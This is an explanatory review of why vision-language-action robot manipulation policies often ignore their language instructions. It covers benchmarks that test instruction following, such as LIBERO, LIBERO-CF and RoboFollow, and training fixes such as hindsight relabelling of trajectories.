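# Training methods that make robot manipulation policies follow their language instructions

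## Why does a policy trained with instructions learn to ignore them?

A robot manipulation policy, in current work a neural network, maps what a robot observes to its next actions. Many policies also take a written instruction, such as "put the bowl in the drawer", so that one network can do many tasks and a person can choose among them. But policies often ignore the instruction. A policy that scores above 95% on a standard benchmark may still do the usual task for a scene when the instruction names a different one, because it learned during training to infer the task from the camera image. Researchers have tried to correct this with new data, new training losses, changes to how the policy generates actions, and rewards for following the instruction.

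### Vision-language-action models

Most of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts from a vision-language model, a network that already relates images to text, and adds a way to output actions. In the dominant design, described in *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the vision-language model encodes the camera images and the instruction, and a second network, the action expert, turns that encoding into continuous movements. The action expert usually starts from random weights, so it learns everything from robot data.

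The output is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions predicted at once. Many action experts produce it by flow matching. During training, the network receives a recorded chunk blended with random noise and learns the direction from the noise to the recording. At run time, it starts from pure noise and follows the learned directions for a few steps (commonly ten) to produce a usable chunk.

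The policy is trained by imitation learning. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and the dataset stores the camera images (v), the robot's actions (a) and the instruction (ℓ) for each episode. Training then adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions likely, by minimising the average of −log π(a|v,ℓ). This loss measures only how well the policy matches the recorded actions, not whether it used the instruction to do so.

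Four base policies recur in this literature. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compiles their sizes and their average success on LIBERO, the benchmark most of the field reports results on.

| Policy | Parameters (billions) | Construction | LIBERO average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.0 | OpenVLA, pretrained on pooled data from many robots, plus a fine-tuning recipe for continuous actions | 97.1% |
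| π0 | 3.3 | The vision-language model PaliGemma plus a flow-matching action expert | 94.1% |
| π0.5 | 3.3 | Successor to π0, with broader pretraining on robot and non-robot data | 96.9% |
| SmolVLA | 2.25 | A smaller model aimed at affordable robots | 88.8% |

### LIBERO and its four suites

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built the benchmark for a different purpose, the study of robots that learn one task after another. It has 130 simulated tasks, each with an instruction and 50 demonstrations by human operators. A task ends in success when the simulator finds its goal conditions true, for example that the bowl is on the plate. VLA papers mostly use four suites of ten tasks:

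- LIBERO-Spatial always has the robot put a bowl on a plate. Two identical bowls are present, and the instruction picks one out by its position.
- LIBERO-Object has the robot pick up and place a different object in each task.
- LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same arrangement throughout and varies only what the robot should do with them.
- LIBERO-Long contains longer tasks from a mixture of scenes.

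In the standard test, the instruction always matches the scene's demonstrations, so a policy that recognises the scene can score as well as one that follows the words, except on Goal. Liu and colleagues found an early hint that the words mattered little when they replaced pretrained embeddings of the task descriptions with embeddings of bare task IDs and performance was no worse. Their policies were much smaller than today's VLAs and learned the tasks in sequence, so the result is not direct evidence about π0.5, but it shows that a policy can score well on a benchmark while using the sentence only as a label.

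### How much the words can add

Information theory gives a limit on what the instruction is worth during training. The relevant quantity is the conditional mutual information I(a;ℓ|v), which measures how much the instruction reveals about the action once the image is known. It satisfies

I(a;ℓ|v) = H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|v,a) ≤ H(ℓ|v).

H(ℓ|v) is an observer's uncertainty, in bits, about the instruction after seeing only the image. H(ℓ|v,a) is the uncertainty that remains after the observer also sees the robot's action. The second term cannot be negative because the list of instructions is finite, and dropping it gives the inequality. So if the instruction can be inferred from the image, H(ℓ|v) is close to zero, and the instruction adds almost no information about the action beyond what the image provides.

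Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, carry this over to the training loss. Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity also equals H(a|v) − H(a|v,ℓ). These two entropies are the lowest average losses that any policy can reach, the first without the instruction and the second with it. If L(v) and L(v,ℓ) stand for those two losses, then

L(v,ℓ) ≤ L(v) ≤ L(v,ℓ) + H(ℓ|v).

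A vision-only policy, one that predicts actions from images without the instruction, thus loses at most H(ℓ|v).

Suppose that 95% of the scenes in a dataset appear with only one task and the other 5% appear with two equally likely ones. The uncertainty about the instruction given the scene is zero bits in the first group and one bit in the second, so on average H(ℓ|v) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 bits. Using the instruction can lower the average loss by at most this amount. A vision-only policy with perfect motor skills would guess wrong in half of the two-task scenes and succeed in 97.5% of all episodes, which would look excellent on most leaderboards. But it would do the wrong thing every time a user gave it a different feasible instruction in a scene that had appeared with only one task.

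The bound is exact for losses based on log-likelihood. Flow matching minimises squared error instead, so the bound's value in bits does not apply. But in the limiting case, where the image determines the instruction, the best prediction is still the same with or without the instruction.

Real datasets come close to this limit because of how people collect them. An operator sets up a scene, repeats one task in it many times, and moves on. Xu and colleagues estimated H(ℓ|v) by training a classifier to guess the instruction from a randomly chosen frame. They got 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ on LIBERO data with ten instructions, and 0.072 on their own pick-and-place dataset, which had 75 instructions and randomised layouts. An overconfident classifier would lower these estimates, so the first is best treated as indistinguishable from zero.

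Sampling frames from the whole episode also matters. Hundreds of frames share one instruction, and in most of them the robot is already moving toward its goal. On LIBERO-Goal, the opening image is compatible with ten tasks, but once the gripper is over the drawer handle, the image is enough to identify the task. Lacking the instruction therefore raises a vision-only policy's loss mainly in the first moments of an episode, and its average training loss can be fairly low even if it picks the wrong task most of the time.

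*RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this complication by counting tasks per starting scene. Its "scene entropy" is the uncertainty about the task given only the initial set-up. For the four LIBERO suites together, this is 0.880 bits, nearly all of it from Goal. Goal's ten tasks share one scene, so if they are equally likely, their entropy is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Goal holds a quarter of all the tasks, so it contributes 0.83 bits to the total. The remaining 0.05 bits is what one pair of tasks sharing a scene would contribute.

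### What happens without any instruction

If this account is right, a policy that never receives an instruction should do well wherever the scene determines the task and perform at chance elsewhere. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *LangForce* as a pilot for their own training method. They masked the instruction throughout the training of a VLA that joins the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to a diffusion-based action expert, and compared it with the same model trained normally. Each model learned all four LIBERO suites together and was tested on 500 episodes per suite.

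| LIBERO suite | With instruction | Vision only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The instructions add six to eight points on Spatial and Long and none on Object. On Goal, the vision-only policy performs as expected for a competent robot that picks one of ten tasks at random (a tenth of 97.4% is 9.7%).

Chen and colleagues found almost the same pattern with a very different policy, which has 48.9 million parameters and no vision-language model. Removing the language input cut its success on Goal from 95.8% to 9.2%, while success on the other suites fell by at most 11.2 points. On RoboTwin 2.0, a 50-task benchmark for two-armed robots in which each scene identifies its task, success was about 2.7 points higher without language than with it. They trained each variant with one random seed, so this small gain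 may be noise. The agreement between this policy and one built on a four-billion-parameter vision-language model is more telling, because it points to the data as the cause.

Averages can hide some of the instruction's effect, though. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated household tasks, Lian and colleagues report about 45% success for the vision-only model and 47.8% for the normal one, and they take the small gap as a sign that the instruction is nearly redundant. But the gap varies by task. The vision-only model was ahead, 54.0% to 50.3%, on the six tasks that end with closing a cabinet, drawer or microwave, and well behind, 42.0% to 58.5%, on the four that start with an object on a plate. The instruction seems to matter a good deal in some of these scenes, with unrelated differences in the others offsetting its effect on the average.

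Their third pilot used BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two large collections of real-robot demonstrations with far more varied scenes. The training loss was 0.13 without the instruction and 0.08 with it. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable and conclude that even diverse data contain visual cues to the task. "Comparable" seems generous, since 0.13 is about 60% higher than 0.08. They then tested the vision-only model in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose images differ visibly from the training data, and its success rate was close to zero.

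They treat this collapse as the key evidence for the vision shortcut, a learned rule that picks the task from visual cues and makes the instruction unnecessary. The collapse is evidence that a policy that depends on such a rule fails in unfamiliar surroundings. But the normally trained model reached 55.2% in the same simulator after training on the same two datasets, so what it had learned was not just the vision-only policy.

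### From an available shortcut to an actual one

Training without instructions shows that a policy can do without them, but not that a policy trained with them ignores them. Testing that requires giving a normally trained policy an instruction that conflicts with the scene. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) does this by keeping the starting state fixed and swapping in the instruction of another task from the same scene. OpenVLA-OFT followed the new instruction on LIBERO-Goal, where the instruction is the only cue, but ignored it on LIBERO-Object, where each target comes with its own arrangement of other objects.

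The bound alone does not predict the second result. When H(ℓ|v) is near zero, a policy that uses the instruction and a policy that uses only the scene fit the demonstrations equally well. Xu and colleagues argue that training settles on the vision-only solution because it is simpler. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about how networks learn and may not hold equally for every model. In the same swapping experiments, π0.5 behaved similarly on the two suites whose instructions add nothing, while OpenVLA-OFT behaved differently on each. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) also reports that models differ in whether their later layers realign the action with the instruction after early layers have drifted toward the visual cue. Low entropy in the data makes it easy for a policy to ignore the instruction, but the model and its pretraining affect whether it learns to do so.

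Even when entropy is high, a policy can learn to use its instructions without understanding what they refer to. Guo and colleagues designed a benchmark with 75 tasks in only six starting configurations, which raises the scene entropy to 3.782 bits. On their measure of whether the policy goes for the right target, π0.5 averaged 55.7% with the instruction and 12.3% with it left empty, so the words clearly steered the policy. But a policy needs only 3.32 bits from the sentence to tell ten training tasks apart, and it can get them by treating each sentence as a code for one of ten memorised movements. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes this habit, in which instructions retrieve familiar trajectories, from following the scene and ignoring the words. A policy with the retrieval habit passes LIBERO-Goal but may still reach for an object's old location after someone moves it. H(ℓ|v) measures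 how much a policy needs to distinguish the instructions in its training set, and the bound does not cover whether it can understand a new one.

### Where one can intervene

The most direct remedy is to raise H(ℓ|v) by changing the data so that the image no longer predicts the instruction. Lian and colleagues recommend that people who collect demonstrations favour ambiguous scenes, but note that recollecting existing datasets at scale would be expensive. Writing new instructions for existing trajectories also helps raise H(ℓ|v) and is cheaper.

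Changing the loss does not raise the ceiling. However, many policies fit the demonstrations almost equally well, and a different loss can change which one training selects. For instance, it can penalise a policy whose internal features reveal the task before the policy has processed the instruction. Another option is to keep training the same and change the inference rule, by computing the action with and without the instruction and amplifying the difference. This fails if the policy ignores the instruction completely, because the two actions are then the same.

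The last option is to train the policy with reinforcement learning, which scores the outcome instead of the match to recorded actions. A robot that does the usual task for a scene when the instruction named a different one then gets no reward. This helps only if the training tasks include such conflicts.

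## What would show that a method has restored attention to the instruction?

Any of these interventions can raise a benchmark score without making the robot do what someone asked. The desired result is goal binding, in which the object, place and action in the instruction determine the policy's goal, including in combinations that its training did not contain. Most published measurements capture only part of this.

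### Standard success rates

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only in the starting positions, which shift too little to notice.

A policy can keep much of its score without an instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the released versions of three VLAs with blank instructions, though all three had been trained with instructions. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0.

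Normal training never includes a blank instruction, so a blank may simply disrupt the policy. With a blank instruction, π0 dropped to 26.8% even on LIBERO-Object, where the scene identifies the task. The drop therefore doesn't establish that π0 pays more attention to language.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, avoid this problem by giving the policy a fluent instruction from a different task in the same suite. The simulator still checks for the original task, so success means the policy did not need the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT retrieved the original object 96% of the time on LIBERO-Object, but scored 0% on LIBERO-Goal. The original OpenVLA lost at least 97% of its success on every suite. These losses are upper limits on how much the policies rely on the words, because a wrong sentence can also confuse a policy. The test also does not show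 whether a robot that stops doing the original task has started doing the new one.

### Reworded instructions

Another common test rewords the instruction and keeps the task the same, but a policy that ignores the instruction can also do well on it. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) perturbed LIBERO in seven ways and found that rewording caused the second-smallest average drop, 25.3 points. Yet when they blanked the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed. When they changed both the instruction and the goal to another object in the scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original target.

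A small drop can thus mean that the policy ignores the words, but a larger drop after some treatment does not show that it has begun to understand them. The original OpenVLA relies heavily on its instruction, yet it seems to respond to the exact wording rather than the meaning. Li and colleagues found that a single paraphrase cut its success on LIBERO-Spatial from 85.6% to 47.6%, and that a set of variants made up mostly of typos and altered capitalisation lowered success by 28.8 points. Across 210 paraphrases, success fell further when the wording was less similar to the training sentence, but whether a human judged the two sentences equivalent in meaning did not predict the drop at all.

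The drop is also easy to remove. Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA for 2,000 more steps on the same demonstrations with paraphrased instructions, after which a paraphrase raised its success by 2.0 points. A control given the same extra training on the original sentences still lost 32.0 points when the instruction was paraphrased. Success under a wrong instruction was 2.4% before the paraphrase training and 2.8% after it, so the policy relied on its instruction as much as before and had only learned to accept a wider range of sentences.

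The size of the drop also depends on the choice of paraphrases. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of reworded LIBERO-Goal instructions. *CoBoVLA* (2026) lists four models that score about 98% on the original instructions and between 46% and 76% on the reworded ones. OpenVLA-OFT loses about 33 points on this benchmark, but only 10.4 on Li and colleagues' paraphrases of the same suite, which leave every reference to an object unchanged. A rewording test is most useful alongside a test in which the instruction's meaning changes and the robot has to do something different.

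### LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO so that the test tasks would no longer match the training tasks. It changes LIBERO's tasks in five ways: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, and the surroundings. Two of these changes directly test goal binding. The Task change keeps the scene but names a different object in the instruction, which exposes a policy that infers the task from the scene. The Position change moves the object without changing the instruction, so it detects whether a policy has memorised where each object usually is.

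Policies fail both tests badly. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects in LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 scored highest, at 38%, and OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. In one demonstration, they removed the salad dressing, and the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

A single LIBERO-PRO average is much less informative. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), for example, averages success over the object, position, wording and task changes. That average can rise because a policy handles recoloured objects better, even if its use of language hasn't changed. Each result also covers only 200 episodes, so at a success rate of 30%, the margin of sampling error is about six points either way.

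### LIBERO-CF

The most direct test of the vision shortcut is LIBERO-CF, by Fang and colleagues. It uses LIBERO's scene layouts with counterfactual instructions, meaning feasible instructions that differ from the one demonstrated in that scene. It has four suites:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only part of the background in the original task.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the trained one.
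- CF-Long (10 tasks) has longer tasks with new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) asks for objects that did not appear in the fine-tuning data.

Each task gets 50 trials and two scores. The grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the instructed object, even if the robot doesn't complete the task. The success rate is the share in which the robot completes the task. Fang and colleagues also compute both scores for the task that the policy learned in that scene, which shows how often it reverts to that task. The averages for untreated policies are below. X-VLA is a 0.9-billion-parameter model they tested alongside the main three.

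| Policy | Instructed task: grounding | Instructed task: success | Trained task: grounding | Trained task: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

π0.5 completes the wrong task more than four times as often as the right one. OpenVLA-OFT almost never does what the instruction asks. X-VLA has the highest averages on the instructed task, but nearly all of its success comes from CF-Long, where it reaches 47.6%. On CF-Object it scores zero.

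Touching an object is a lenient criterion because the gripper can touch both objects in one trial. On CF-Spatial, π0 touched the instructed object in 70.9% of trials and the trained one in 37.1%, so it touched both in some trials. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* uses a stricter measure that counts only the object on which the gripper first closes. By this measure, π0.5 scores 30.3% on CF-Spatial, 7.4% on CF-Object and 15.5% on CF-OOD, compared with 39.3%, 11.4% and 20.7% in Fang and colleagues' paper. The success rates in the two papers agree to within half a percentage point, so the different measures probably explain most of the gap. A method's grounding rate should therefore be compared only with a baseline that uses the same measure.

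Some researchers also examine a policy's internal features. *When Listening Becomes Easier*, for instance, uses two measures, action margin and language share, to estimate from these features whether the visual cue or the instruction is steering the policy. Such measures can be computed without running the robot, but they are only proxies for what it does.

### Taking the trained object away

Policies might score low on LIBERO-CF because they cannot perform the new tasks at all. Fang and colleagues checked this by removing the trained object from the CF-Spatial scenes and keeping the instructions the same.

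| Policy | Grounding: before → after | Success: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% → 64.4% | 20.0% → 40.0% |

Average success doubled. The policies had not changed, so they must already have had the skill to succeed in these extra cases, and the trained object had been diverting them. This is encouraging for methods that add no new demonstrations, because the policies have some unused skill that such methods could bring out.

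It is weaker evidence that the policies understood the words. With one object fewer on the table, a policy that ignored the instruction would also end up at the right object more often. A wrong-instruction test in the scenes with the object removed is needed to separate these explanations. Since 60% of trials still failed, the policies' tendency to go to the trained object cannot be the only problem.

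### When a policy chooses correctly and still fails

A success rate doesn't distinguish between choosing the wrong goal and lacking the skill to achieve the right one. Fang and colleagues separated the two clearly in real-robot trials. They fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration of each alternative task, then ran ten trials per instruction.

In a scene with three identical cups, a robot trained mainly on the middle cup was asked for the left one. It picked up the middle cup in eight trials and the left cup in one. In another scene, the robot was asked for a can of Pringles. It reached for the can in eight trials but picked it up in only two. The success rates are similar, 10% and 20%, but the robot mostly ignored the instruction in the first scene and mostly failed to grasp the object in the second. More grasping practice would therefore help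 mainly with the Pringles.

The LIBERO-CF averages show a similar mixture. π0.5 completed the trained task in about 93% of the trials in which it touched the trained object (60.9 divided by 65.6), but completed the instructed task in about 43% of the trials in which it touched the instructed object (13.2 divided by 30.8). Lack of practice probably explains much of the difference. Some of it may be a failure to follow the instruction, because a gripper can brush the right object on its way to the wrong one, or pick up the right object and put it in the wrong place.

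Guo and colleagues limit the effect of clumsiness in their RoboFollow benchmark by using simple objects and motions that the policy has practised. They also score each stage of a task separately for intent (whether the robot went for the right thing) and execution (whether it succeeded). π0.5's average for execution is only 2.7 points below its average for intent, so clumsiness explains little of its shortfall on the benchmark. A fifth of the score depends on the robot stopping once it has finished, which matters because a robot can follow an instruction and then carry on with its usual routine. When Fang and colleagues asked π0.5 to put only the apple on the tray, it frequently added the banana, as it had in training.

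### Four levels of evidence

The evidence for a method can be sorted by how much it rules out.

| What the test shows | How a policy without goal binding could pass |
|---|---|
| Behaviour changes when the words change | The new words disturb the usual behaviour without selecting the right goal |
| The robot reaches the instructed object | The sentence retrieves a memorised location, and the object happens to be there |
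| The robot completes the instructed task | The corrective training included this scene and instruction, and the policy memorised the pair |
| The ability extends to objects, goals and combinations absent from the corrective training | The new cases resemble the training cases closely enough for memorised behaviour to work |

A change in behaviour is the easiest evidence to produce. Fang and colleagues mapped π0.5's grasps over 50 trials on CF-Spatial tasks and found that they clustered tightly around the trained object under the trained instruction, but spread over both that object and the instructed one under a counterfactual instruction. The words had an effect, but it was often too weak to direct the grasp to the instructed object. A method can also suppress the trained behaviour without making the policy much better at following the new instruction. The stronger version of Counterfactual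 Action Guidance, which amplifies the instruction's effect at inference, cut OpenVLA-OFT's success at the trained task from 78.6% to 41.0%, but raised success at the instructed task only from 0.4% to 2.1%.

Reaching the instructed object is better evidence if the object has been moved from its usual place. In RoboFollow's tests of spatial relations, π0's intent score fell from 98.2% in familiar layouts to 0.0% after the objects swapped positions. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found that both π0 and π0-FAST, a variant that outputs actions as discrete tokens, tend to retrieve memorised movements. A method that strengthens this habit would raise the grounding rate when objects stay in their usual places, but would not help when they have been moved.

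Completing the task rules out accidental contact and shows that the policy has the necessary skill, but it does not rule out memorisation. If a method trains on the new instructions in the test scenes, the policy can memorise a second behaviour for each scene. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) raised success from 0% to 90% by training on one extra task, but only to 28% by training on many. A high score on a few corrected tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method has restored attention to instructions in general.

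Transfer is the last of the four, the closest to goal binding and the hardest to fake. RoboFollow tests it by keeping the layout fixed and recombining attributes and actions that the policy learned separately. On tasks that combine properties such as colour and size, π0.5's intent score fell from 100.0% to 32.4%. In a small trial on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with training instructions and in 6 of 40 with new ones, though the two sets also differed in which actions they required. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* reports a similarly low score on its benchmark, LIBERO-Gen, where π0.5 was the best policy tested on new combinations of tasks, with 21.2%.

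Whether a result counts as transfer depends on the method's training data as well as the benchmark. LIBERO-CF tests a policy on new tasks if the policy learned only from the standard LIBERO demonstrations. If the policy's corrective training included the same scenes with the same alternative instructions, the tasks are familiar, and a high score would be about as informative as a high score on LIBERO.

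## Does relabelling trajectories with what the robot actually did help?

Many researchers change the data by keeping the recorded trajectories and rewriting the instructions attached to them. Suppose someone asks a robot to put a green container in a bowl, and it puts a roll of tape there instead. The trajectory fails at its original task, but it is a good example of "put the tape in the bowl". Hindsight relabelling makes use of this in four steps:

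1. Record a trajectory, either from a human operator or from the policy itself.
2. Infer an instruction that the trajectory fulfils. This is the hindsight label.
3. Store the trajectory with its new label, usually alongside the original pair.
4. Train on the result, by imitation or by reinforcement learning.

Inferring the instruction is the difficult part. Early work left it to simulators and people, and recent work mostly uses vision-language models.

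### From goal positions to sentences

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, popularised relabelling in reinforcement learning. They give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary algorithm would learn little from the miss, but the shot would have scored if the net had been further right. Their algorithm stores each step of an episode twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal the episode reached, and calculates the reward for each. This works because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not what those actions do. In a toy task of flipping n bits to match a target, a standard algorithm succeeded only up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it succeeded up to 50.

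The goals in that work were positions, which the algorithm could read directly from the simulator. In a box-pushing task, for example, the achieved goal was the box's final position. Relabelling with language requires something to describe what happened. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) assumed a supervisor that could describe any scene and check whether a sentence was true of it. The policy pushed coloured objects around a simulated table until the instruction became true, and it learned poorly without relabelling because rewards were much rarer.

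Jiang and colleagues also replaced each sentence with an arbitrary code. The codes worked at least as well as sentences when there were few instructions, but much worse as the number grew. In a harder test, they removed from the training set every instruction with "red" in its first half. The policy then completed 8.1 of the removed instructions per episode, compared with 20.1 of the training instructions. A policy that received the same sentences in an encoding without their word-by-word structure completed 0.8 of the removed instructions. So training on relabelled language transferred somewhat to unseen instructions, at least with perfectly accurate labels and a small vocabulary.

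*Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Lynch and Sermanet, 2020) applied the idea to imitation learning. Operators "played" in a simulated room with no assigned task, opening drawers, pressing buttons and moving blocks. Annotators watched random clips, less than 1% of the data, and wrote for each an instruction that would take the robot from the first frame to the last. On the rest, the policy learned to reach the final image of each clip, so most of its motor skill came from clips without labels. Given instructions in words, it succeeded 68.6% of the time across 18 kinds of task. A policy trained on play data cut to the size of a conventional demonstration set succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 20.0% for one trained on the conventional set.

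Hindsight labels alone cannot explain that gap, because the conventional demonstrations had them too. The play data covered more behaviours and more of the transitions between them, and the policies trained on it recovered better from early mistakes. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from better motor skill rather than closer attention to the instructions.

### DIAL

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, used a model to do most of the labelling. Operators had recorded 80,000 demonstrations on a real kitchen robot in response to 551 standard commands. People wrote two descriptions for each of 2,800 demonstrations. Xiao and colleagues used these descriptions to fine-tune CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, to match a description to the first and last frames of a demonstration.

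DIAL then scored 18,719 candidate instructions, some from the human annotators and others from the language model GPT-3, against each demonstration. For each demonstration, it kept the instructions that the tuned model gave a probability of at least 0.2, which produced 38,516 new pairs of demonstrations and instructions.

On 60 instructions absent from training, the policy trained with these extra pairs succeeded in 60.0% of 80 trials, compared with 42.5% without them. Rewriting the instructions without looking at the images lowered success to 27.5% when synonyms replaced individual words and to 30.0% when GPT-3 proposed whole new instructions. In a scene with several cans, the DIAL policy picked up the left, middle or right one as instructed, while the other policies repeated one motion or chose a can at random. Xiao and colleagues give no separate success rate for this example, but success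 across all spatial instructions rose from 46.0% to 68.0%.

The annotators and CLIP received only the first and last frames, so the labels could describe what had changed but not how. Later work uses the whole trajectory. For example, in robot navigation, *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) writes new instructions for entire paths and adds a step to verify their meaning.

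### What a new label can add

The information argument explains why DIAL's labels helped and the synonyms did not. Let b be the behaviour that the robot carries out, such as which can it picks up. As with single actions, what the instruction ℓ adds to the opening image v is

I(b;ℓ|v) = H(b|v) − H(b|v,ℓ) ≤ H(b|v).

Relabelling a fixed dataset changes ℓ but leaves every image and action as it was, so H(b|v) stays the same. A new label can only reduce H(b|v,ℓ), the uncertainty about the behaviour that remains once the instruction is known. Here are four versions of a dataset in which the robot faces three cans:

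| Recorded behaviour | Labels | Uncertainty about the label | Information about the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the left can | One fixed sentence | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Always the left can | Eight equally common paraphrases | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Each can equally often | "Pick up a can" | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Each can equally often | "Pick up the left can", and so on | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

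The paraphrases raise H(ℓ|v) to three bits, so the image no longer predicts the instruction. But the image still predicts the action, so the policy can still learn the demonstrated behaviour without using the instruction. A high H(ℓ|v) is therefore necessary for instruction following, but not sufficient. Relabelling the demonstrations in LIBERO-Object would have the same problem, however good the new sentences were, because each arrangement of objects comes with only one behaviour.

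The last two rows are close to what happened in DIAL. A command such as "pick up a coke can" covered several behaviours in the same kind of scene, and the new labels distinguished them. Play data gives relabelling even more behaviours to distinguish, since the operator does many things in one room. A policy's own attempts can also raise H(b|v) itself, because they may include behaviours that nobody demonstrated in that scene.

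### FineVLA

In *FineVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to describe the same behaviour in more detail. They selected 47,159 varied trajectories from ten public datasets. A vision-language model drafted a step-by-step description of each, and human reviewers corrected the drafts against the video. The descriptions cover ten aspects of the motion, including which arm moves, where it touches the object and from which direction it approaches. The average instruction grew from 9.3 words to 96.8.

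They then trained policies on different mixtures of the original and detailed labels, aiming to keep the images and actions fixed, but it is unclear how far they succeeded. According to the paper's appendix, every trajectory has both labels, and the mixture determines only which one the policy sees. But the main text describes the detailed set as a selected subset, with 5,872 of the 86,662 trajectories in the larger of two collections. If the main text is right, changing the mixture would also change how often the policy trains on each trajectory.

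The best evidence comes from Hu and colleagues' tests on a real two-armed robot. They set up nearly identical scenes and changed one detail of the instruction, such as whether to pick up the red pen or the blue one. They ran ten trials per variant and gave partial credit for each completed step, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the instruction specifies | Original labels | Equal mixture | Detailed labels |
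|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the pen | 22 | 40 | 25 |
| Whether the pen is lying or standing | 24 | 47 | 41 |
| Direction of approach | 60 | 78 | 70 |
| Direction of rotation | 76 | 86 | 80 |
| Which arm to use | 60 | 64 | 60 |
| Arm and bowl in a new combination | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The largest gains are for pose, colour and approach, which Hu and colleagues say the original labels left unspecified. This fits the information argument, since if the demonstrations include two ways of acting in the same scene and the old label covers both, a more specific label can provide up to one bit of information about which to use. But the score for clearing a table also rose, from 72 to 84, and that task involves no choice between variants, so better motor skill may account for part of the improvement.

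Detailed labels alone did worse than the mixture in every row. Hu and colleagues suggest that a policy trained only on long descriptions gets too little practice with the short commands people give it at test time.

Only the last row tests transfer. The robot had learned to put a block in the right bowl with its right arm and in the left bowl with its left arm, and the new instruction asked it to use its left arm and the right bowl. The policy scored 10 for completing a few early steps, but it still failed to pair the chosen arm with the new bowl. Detailed labels made the policy more responsive to single details, but it still couldn't reliably recombine them.

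In Hu and colleagues' largest training set-up, success on RoboTwin rose from 71.8% with the original labels to 86.8% with the equal mixture. However, Chen and colleagues found that a policy could do as well on RoboTwin 2.0 without any language. The gain may come from detailed labels helping the policy learn the movements, so it is weak evidence that the policy follows its instructions.

### Learning from failed attempts

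Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, relabel a policy's failures while it is still training. They build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. In their simulated experiments, a group has eight attempts. Attempt i earns a reward Rᵢ of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and its advantage is

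Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ),

where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation and δ is a small constant. Training makes actions with positive advantages more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

Their method, Learning from Hindsight (LfH), adds a second round of scoring whenever a group's mean reward is below 0.8:

1. It picks one failed attempt at random and shows the video to a vision-language model, with a list of the objects in the scene.
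2. The model decides whether the gripper touched anything. If not, it answers "Nothing" and LfH discards the label. Otherwise, it writes a short instruction describing what the robot did.
3. The model judges all eight attempts against this new instruction. Success earns 1, failure earns 0 and an unclear outcome earns 0.5.
4. GRPO trains on the new scores as well as the original ones.

All eight attempts share one new instruction because GRPO compares them with each other, and scores on different tasks would not be comparable. Relabelling therefore doesn't help when every attempt does the same thing, because they all earn the same new reward and the advantages are zero again.

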